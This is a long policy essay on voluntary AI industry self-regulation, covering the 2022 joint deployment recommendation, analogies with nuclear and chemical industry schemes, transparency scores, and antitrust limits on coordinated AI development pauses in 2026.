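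To "mitigate unintentional harm", a provider should evaluate its model thoroughly, reduce sources of bias in the training text, and use techniques such as learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the kind of answers people rate highly. It should also document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and give safety advice for each model and use. Evaluation is the hardest of these steps. OpenAI had written in March that the available academic tests often missed the risks it saw in practice, so a provider would have had to devise its own. Two providers could both claim a "comprehensive" evaluation after very different amounts of work.

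The last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", covers three practices:

- Build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek broad input, which in practice means hiring with this in mind and consulting outsiders before decisions are final.
- Publicly disclose lessons about safety and misuse, as OpenAI had done in March.
- Treat all labour in the supply chain with respect, both in-house and at outside firms. The companies give one example, that labellers should be able to opt out of a task.

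Publishing lessons is the practice that most needs cooperation, for the same reason as incident sharing.

Outsiders could check whether a provider follows some of the recommendations. Anyone can read its usage guidelines and documentation, and testers can try to get past its filters. Only employees, contractors or an auditor would know how it treats its labellers or whether it listened to the people it consulted.

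### Supporters who promised nothing

Five organisations supplied statements of support. Anthropic wrote that language models had "significant inherent safety issues" and called the practices an important step. John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed "these and other efforts" to reduce harm and to warn users where they need to be careful. Google called the text a thoughtful step towards documentation and safety, and Microsoft wrote that the industry must keep sharing best practices. VentureBeat reported the next day that Google's support came from Google Cloud Platform. The article did not list Microsoft, which may have joined later.

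None of the developers among them undertook to follow the seven practices. They welcomed the effort and stopped there.

Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was the most critical supporter. He commended the companies for a first step but wanted academics, civil society and more of the industry to help write more detailed principles, because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. His concern was reasonable, since three companies that sell API access had written advice for the whole field, including developers who release their models openly, and data labelers had no visible part in writing it.

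### Advice rather than an agreement

In a recommendation, companies advise others on what to do. A standard sets requirements precise enough for an inspector to decide whether a company meets them, as ISO 14000 does for environmental management. In a commitment, a company promises to do something itself, as OpenAI did in its Charter, but it can break that promise. A contract gives the other party the right to go to court if the company breaks its promise.

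The 2022 recommendation contains no measure of success, deadline or penalty for ignoring it, and it names no one to monitor compliance. The companies' one clear promise was to update the practices over time, but they set no date for doing so. VentureBeat called the practices rather abstract and saw no real way to enforce them, even among the companies that had signed up. It suggested that the companies might be preparing early for the European Union's AI Act, which was still in draft.

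One part of the recommendation, the provider's terms of use, becomes a contract when a customer accepts it. The customer then has to obey the terms and can lose access for breaking them. The provider has no comparable obligation, since it can relax its own rules without breaching the recommendation.

There was a good argument for starting with advice, because in 2022 nobody knew which precautions worked. If OpenAI and its competitors had agreed on a binding standard in 2020, it might well have included a cap on output length, which turned out to do little. Loose advice lets each company find out what helps. But it needs regular revision to be very useful, and a company can endorse it and do nothing.

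This limits what the recommendation could change in the game that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. Of their five factors, it hardly affects trust, because careless companies could sign it as easily as careful ones. It doesn't penalize cutting corners, so it barely changes low advantage or shared downside. It could help most with shared upside and low exposure, because companies that publish their lessons make careful work cheaper for everyone who does it.

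In the earlier game with payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1, for example, a company cooperates if its trust in its rival is above 50%. If shared lessons save each careful company 0.2, the payoffs for mutual care and for being careful alone rise to 3.2 and 0.2, and the threshold falls to 40%. But if the payoff for cutting corners alone is 5, each company still does best by cutting corners, even with the saving. Companies in that position need an outside penalty or reward to cooperate.

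### Two older schemes: nuclear power and chemicals

Askell and colleagues cited the nuclear power and chemical industries as examples of self-regulation. Each industry began regulating itself after an accident damaged the reputation of all its companies, and the results differed.

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The business scholars King and Lenox draw on his work in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and note that it helped INPO to be able to take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation had already reduced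 competition between them.

The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities, such as running a programme to reduce waste, but let each company choose its own targets. Members assessed themselves once a year, and the association had expelled nobody for poor performance by the time of the study.

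| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | 2022 joint recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | INPO itself, with the regulator behind it | Each company, on itself | Nobody |
| Strongest penalty | The regulator could close a plant | Expulsion, which the association never used | None |
| Competition among the companies | Limited by regulation | Ordinary commercial competition | Strong and growing |

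King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used the US government's public records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

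Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 units a year, where one unit is roughly the normal spread between comparable plants. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the link was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during those years. They therefore hesitate to claim that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed it up.

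Members look even worse when each group is compared with its own record before the programme. After 1989, non-members sped up their emissions cuts by almost 11 percentage points a year, and members by less than 2. The gap is smaller when counting plants instead of firms (about 13 points against 6). Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

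The study covers only emissions, and members may have improved in other ways, such as preparing for emergencies. If members reported their emissions more fully in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The statistical models also explain only a small part of the differences between firms.

King and Lenox explain the result by opportunism. A poor performer can join a scheme that has no penalties, benefit from its reputation and make no further effort. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three problems: adverse selection (the wrong companies join), moral hazard (members slacken once they have joined) and free riding. King and Lenox propose penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know what a company is doing and have no stake in it. The chemical industry later moved in this direction, and a writer in Chemical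 Processing says the programme includes mandatory compliance and auditing.

The 2022 recommendation was weaker than the early form of Responsible Care because it had no members, codes or annual self-assessments. The AI companies had the advantage that so few of them were writing the rules, but they had no regulator ready to step in and no public record comparable to the chemical industry's emissions data. King and Lenox say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is still one of them. A 2026 report on 13 providers, including Cohere and OpenAI, found much better information about how people use the models, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown (Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

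### Did the companies update it?

The three companies expected their advice to "change significantly over time", but it does not seem to have changed. OpenAI's page still had the June 2022 text in August 2026, and AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* still called the practices preliminary in the spring of 2025. In those years, language models went from writing text on request to running code and using the internet for hours at a time, which the seven practices do not cover.

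Other organisations took over the work of writing deployment guidance. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), later expanded, has separate checklists for different kinds of model and release, and each item lists baseline and recommended practices. One baseline practice, on reducing "potential sources of bias in training corpora", is close to the 2022 wording, so Partnership on AI may have borrowed from the three companies. The checklists are still voluntary, but they cover topics the 2022 text left out, including outside evaluation, incident reporting and rules for retiring a model.

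### The data labellers in Kenya

In January 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) reported on people in Kenya who had labelled text for OpenAI. From November 2021, OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to an outsourcing firm, some of them describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023)). The lowest-paid labellers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers Earning Less than $2* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped build its tool for tagging harmful content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic*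 (2023).

This work began seven months before the joint recommendation, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI ignored its own advice. OpenAI had already acknowledged in March 2022 that protecting the mental health of people who label toxic data was a challenge for the whole industry, and the recommended practice on labour may reflect what it had learned.

The case shows a conflict inside the recommendation. Providers rely partly on people who read the worst material to filter content and train models to behave better. The more thoroughly a provider follows the advice on misuse and harmful output, the more of this work it needs, and competition gives it a reason to pay little for it.

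It also shows how little the labour practice requires. The three companies wanted "high standards" for working conditions but did not mention pay, so it was unclear whether $1.32 an hour met them. The later guidance from the Partnership on AI is easier to apply. It recommends that providers pay labellers more than the local living wage or hire firms that do, let workers opt out of tasks, and give them a simple way to report problems.

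### What the three companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled mainly by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, gives AI developers a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. It first appeared in October 2023, 16 months after the recommendation. Some of its topics correspond loosely to the seven practices. The scores below, from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), are the share of available points:

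| Topic | Closest practice | OpenAI | Cohere | AI21 Labs | Average of ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Publish usage guidelines | 80% | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| Mitigations | Reduce harmful behaviour | 60% | 20% | 0% | 26% |
| Risks | Document weaknesses | 57% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Labour | Treat labour with respect | 14% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

OpenAI scored well on usage policy, where the companies' advice was most concrete. Cohere and AI21 Labs were below average on usage policy and mitigations, and all three were below average on labour. The scores measure disclosure, so a company that treated its labellers well but published nothing about it would still score low. But the companies had also recommended documentation and disclosure, so low scores do mean they fell short of that part of their own advice.

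Their total scores then moved in different directions:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Cohere | 34 | Declined to take part | Declined to take part |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

AI21 Labs' score rose in 2024 although the researchers assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. Instead of searching for public information as they had before, they asked each company to submit a report and then discussed the scores with it (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). About half of AI21 Labs' points came from information it had not published before. The company had recommended documentation in 2022 but published little of it until researchers asked specific questions and ranked it against its competitors. The researchers asked OpenAI the same questions, but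 its score rose by only one point.

OpenAI's 14-point drop in 2025 is harder to interpret. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. Part of the drop may come from this stricter marking. Yet IBM and Writer, another company that sells to businesses, increased their scores under the same rules, and IBM reached 95. OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points for the data, labour and computing behind its model.

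Cohere was one of seven companies that declined to take part in 2025. One argued that this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to other businesses, but Wan and colleagues do not say which one. The three highest scorers, including AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)).

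### Joint pledges since 2023

The next joint texts were voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. They covered matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. Cohere and seven other companies joined in September. The same summer, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on the safety of the most advanced models. OpenAI had signed the 2022 recommendation, and the other three had supported it. Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum by May 2024. AI21 Labs joined neither initiative, according to a table by Bommasani and colleagues.

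Forum membership has not made companies unusually open. The five members in the 2025 index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have no incentive to earn an outstanding one. Responsible Care had similar difficulty getting its members to do better than other firms.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% of the available points, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with good but secret security would also have scored badly, and a rival deciding whom to trust could not see that security either.

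At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Cohere, went further. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders could then see who had published a framework on time, but they could not stop a company from rewriting its framework afterwards, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026.

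Companies have also been late with disclosures they had promised. According to Stanford University (2025), Google published the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model long after releasing the model, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. The commitment was specific enough for the lawmakers to notice the delay. The 2022 recommendation set no date for any document, so nobody could have made the same complaint under it.

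On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Neither the 2022 recommendation nor early Responsible Care had an outside auditor. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. By King and Lenox's reasoning, its effect will depend on whether the auditors can report bad findings to someone who can impose a penalty, as INPO could.

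## Where antitrust law limits cooperation between AI companies

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs took little legal risk when they published joint advice in 2022, but they might have broken the law if they had agreed not to release stronger models before a certain date. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from making deals at their customers' expense, and an agreement to slow down can look like such a deal even when its purpose is safety.

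### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide from autumn 2026, explains the two tests courts use. Price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and limiting output are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without considering their benefits. Most other agreements between rivals fall under the "rule of reason", where a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private lawsuit can owe three times the damage it caused.

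Under either test, public safety is a weak defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, points out that the engineers' argument closely resembles the argument against racing between AI developers.

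Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit "technical development," among other things, and that wording fits a joint pause fairly well. An agreement is exempt if the companies prove that it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a case in which European regulators fined car makers about a billion dollars. The companies had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required.

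Both systems usually permit joint research. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge it under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities in advance are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for an agreement on the pace of AI development.

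### The guidelines that Askell and colleagues relied on

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, published guidelines in 2000 on collaboration among competitors. Askell and colleagues could point to them when they recommended joint research in 2019. The guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. These covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, and joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work.

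If six laboratories could build the most advanced models, three of them could have researched safety together within the second zone, but adding a fourth would have taken the project outside it. The agencies might still have approved the larger project after a closer look. But neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so the guidelines gave little assurance to companies that wanted to pause together.

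The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that they opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, closed the comment period in May, and had not issued one by July. Many of the antitrust experts polled in mid-November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance.

When the two agencies withdrew the guidelines, companies lost a fairly dependable way to predict what the federal government would do, but no cooperation became illegal. The guidelines described how the agencies intended to use their discretion, and they never bound judges, private plaintiffs or the states. A company with a specific plan can still ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

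### A promise by engineers instead of companies

O'Keefe, a lawyer who also worked on policy at OpenAI, looked for a kind of agreement that might at least avoid automatic condemnation. His solution was for engineers to make the promise as members of a profession. American courts apply antitrust law to doctors, lawyers and engineers, but sometimes a little more gently than to ordinary businesses. From the Supreme Court's decisions O'Keefe draws three conditions for a professional rule to get the rule of reason:

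- A professional body issues it.
- It does not directly affect prices or the amount produced.
- It corrects a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work.

A code of ethics that forbade AI engineers to build unsafe systems could plausibly meet all three. Engineers know much more than their clients about whether a system is safe. In 1999 the Supreme Court required a fuller review of dentists' limits on advertising, partly because patients find dental work hard to judge. Engineers already have similar rules. The ethics board of the engineers' society decided that an engineer could not remove emergency exit lights from a building's plans to save money, even on a supervisor's orders. Apart from the 1978 case on bidding, O'Keefe knows of no antitrust suit against a rule of engineering ethics.

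The third condition requires the benefit to reach the customers, so reducing harm to bystanders does not count. Such harm was one of the main reasons Askell and colleagues expected too little spending on safety.

O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for the gentler test, and his closest precedent shows that an agreement judged under that test may still be illegal. The American Medical Association had told doctors not to associate professionally with chiropractors, whose methods it considered unscientific. In 1983 an appeals court declined to treat this boycott as automatically illegal. After a new trial, a judge found it illegal anyway, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 1990.

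AI engineers are also in a weaker position than doctors. They have no professional body that can take away a licence, and many own shares in their employers, so they could hardly deny a financial interest in a rule that delayed a rival's product.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The legal risk depends mostly on what the companies agree to do. The ratings below are rough and apply to American law.

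| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Low | Technical facts about a danger do not set prices or output |
| Adopting common deployment practices | Low if voluntary, higher if binding | Every standard keeps some products off the market |
| Agreeing to delay a release or training run | High | It resembles a limit on output |
| Ceasing to compete in order to assist a rival | Low if a company stops alone, high if it agrees to stop | The market loses a competitor |

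The agencies addressed something close to the first kind in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats the statement as a useful model for AI, under which companies may share technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it but should be wary of sharing prices, costs, customers or plans. A laboratory could therefore tell its competitors that a certain trick gets past the safety training of released models, but adding that its next model had the same weakness and would come out in March would also reveal its plans.

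Common deployment practices are harder to judge. In a 1988 case, *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court observed that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, but it also saw large benefits in safety standards that rest on objective expert judgement and on procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result. The steel companies in that case had biased a fire safety association's vote. When the association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, they recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, which failed by four votes.

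The 2022 joint recommendation was safe by this test because each provider remained free to ignore it. A binding version would have been riskier, especially if it had set a maximum standard as well as a minimum. The European car makers were fined for agreeing not to exceed a standard. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior antitrust official quoted by Clubic, warns that laboratories could face similar accusations if they agreed not to use a safety measure.

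*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the third kind through a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and stops work on any model that fails. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract, a court may treat it as a plain limit on output. The risk is lower if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, but one company's failure still keeps another's product off the market.

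The scheme works best with notices, inspections and penalties, which would let rivals trust one another. These features also make it riskiest under antitrust law, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement exists.

Some lawyers think a pause could survive an antitrust challenge. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restraints necessary to a useful collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories should have talked about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. A court would still want to see that the joint project was real.

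The fourth kind includes the assist clause in OpenAI's Charter. A company may leave a market on its own, but it may not agree with a competitor to leave. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled such a deal illegal in a case involving two companies that sold bar exam courses. One had agreed to withdraw from Georgia in return for a share of the other's revenue there, and the price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400.

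OpenAI could reduce the risk by deciding alone to stop and discussing help only after it has stopped, but it would then have less power to insist on conditions such as inspections or a seat on the rival's board.

If the assistance took the form of a merger, the Clayton Act would apply, which bans acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. The companies would have to notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before closing a large deal, and the agencies could ask a court to stop it. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. They presume a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100, to above 1,800. If four AI companies had 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the market, the total would be 2,850, and a merger of the two largest would raise it by 2,000. The larger the market share a company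 brought to the leader, the more concentration would rise. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, but their trust in the leader to build AGI safely would not count as a benefit to competition. European regulators would also review a large merger.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* reports that they acknowledged that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone, and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They asked for pace coordination, an agreement among developers to slow or time the development of more capable systems.

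In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps, starting with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with other governments. Only the first step is free of antitrust risk, since a company can admit evaluators without asking its rivals. In the second, companies might agree that a model with a certain ability must pass specific safety checks before anyone develops it further. They might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support, and in a footnote he mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

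Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed agreement the same day. But Altman differed on the law, writing that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A few days later his policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that these talks seemed to concern safety work rather than a broader agreement to slow down.

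Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that laboratories already have a strong reason to fix their models, because consumers will not buy dangerous ones. His argument assumes consumers can recognise a dangerous product, which Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX".

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's company SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down together, which would give subscribers smaller improvements for the same money. They accept that any company may slow down by itself.

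The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. The executives' public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one because none of them named a date or a limit, and the July letter is weak evidence because it came from employees. The plaintiffs could still win, because in 1939 the Supreme Court allowed judges to infer a conspiracy when rivals knowingly accept an invitation to join a common plan.

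Officials were unenthusiastic about a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient and offered a meeting to any laboratory that had a concrete concern. The department was also considering new guidance.

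### A real barrier or an excuse?

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Others put the point more mildly. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law does not prohibit genuine work on safety and security. Miller, a lawyer who advises companies, also thinks they have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The pauses of 2026 partly support this view, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on advanced models without a waiver or an agreement.

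The opposing argument concerns cases where stopping alone would hurt a company too much or achieve too little. Felstead thinks a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against a joint pause even if the company might win in court, because it would first face years of litigation, the threat of triple damages, and state attorneys general who do not have to follow federal policy. The class action, filed six days after Amodei's essay, makes this concern more plausible.

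Legal risk can make cooperation harder in the two-company game from 2019. For example, suppose a company gets 3 if both are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 2 if only it cuts corners, and 1 if both cut corners. Being careful is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the companies can be careful together only by signing an agreement, and the risk of a lawsuit lowers each one's payoff for mutual care from 3 to 2.5, that threshold rises to 67%. If the risk lowers the payoff by more than 1, cutting corners is better whatever the rival does.

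Much of the disagreement disappears once the four kinds of cooperation are considered separately. The sceptics are right that companies can start sharing findings and writing voluntary standards now, and OpenAI says it has. Felstead's worry is justified for an agreement on pace, and general assurances from officials don't remove it. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption permitting a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" in Amodei's essay.

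Informal government approval would not protect companies from antitrust law either. In *Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil companies that propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of the scheme did not make it legal. The White House accord of September 2026 would presumably protect companies no better if they used it to agree on release dates.

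Few of the experts polled by the Chamber of Commerce wanted a formal exemption. The most common answer was that current law is adequate, with help from guidance or a prompt business review letter. One expert objected to courts or agencies weighing safety against lost competition. The expert argued that this might be unlawful after the engineers' case, and that if safety can justify a restraint, people will soon offer other worthy goals as justifications too.

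### Who gains from a safety agreement

Ferguson compared combining regulation with an exemption to digging a moat, since both could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. The French developer Mistral made a similar complaint. Cohere and Mistral have a commercial interest in this argument, but the steel companies' conduct in *Allied Tube* shows that established companies can use rule-writing to shut out competitors.

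A safety rule can favour large companies even if no one intends it to. If an outside audit costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the audit, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. The companies that write the tests may also test for dangers they already know how to control. A cap on training that takes effect after the leading companies have finished their largest models would keep them ahead.

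A pause that binds only the leading companies lets everyone else catch up. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could make the world less safe. Leading companies therefore have a sincere reason to include smaller rivals in a pause, but they would also want to include them if they were only protecting their position. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

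Antitrust authorities want more independent rivals, but in the 2013 racing model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more rivals usually make the race more dangerous. Entrenching the existing companies might therefore make it safer. But companies that no longer fear newcomers can charge more and be less responsive, and, as Askell and colleagues noted, cooperation among them raises safety only to the level that suits them as a group.

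### A law instead of an agreement

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Congress would also have to decide which developers the statute covers, and the worry about newcomers is better settled there than in a private meeting.

The 2026 bills are narrower. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This exemption would protect cooperation that already carries the least antitrust risk. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable, lawmakers added it to the annual defence bill, which was still under negotiation at the start of December.

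The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has been reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Because every covered company would have the same duties, none would need its rivals to promise to carry them out.

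Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the underlying framework covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, which would exempt most newcomers. The government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The order would stop only that company's model, and other companies would still need an agreement if they wanted to slow down together.
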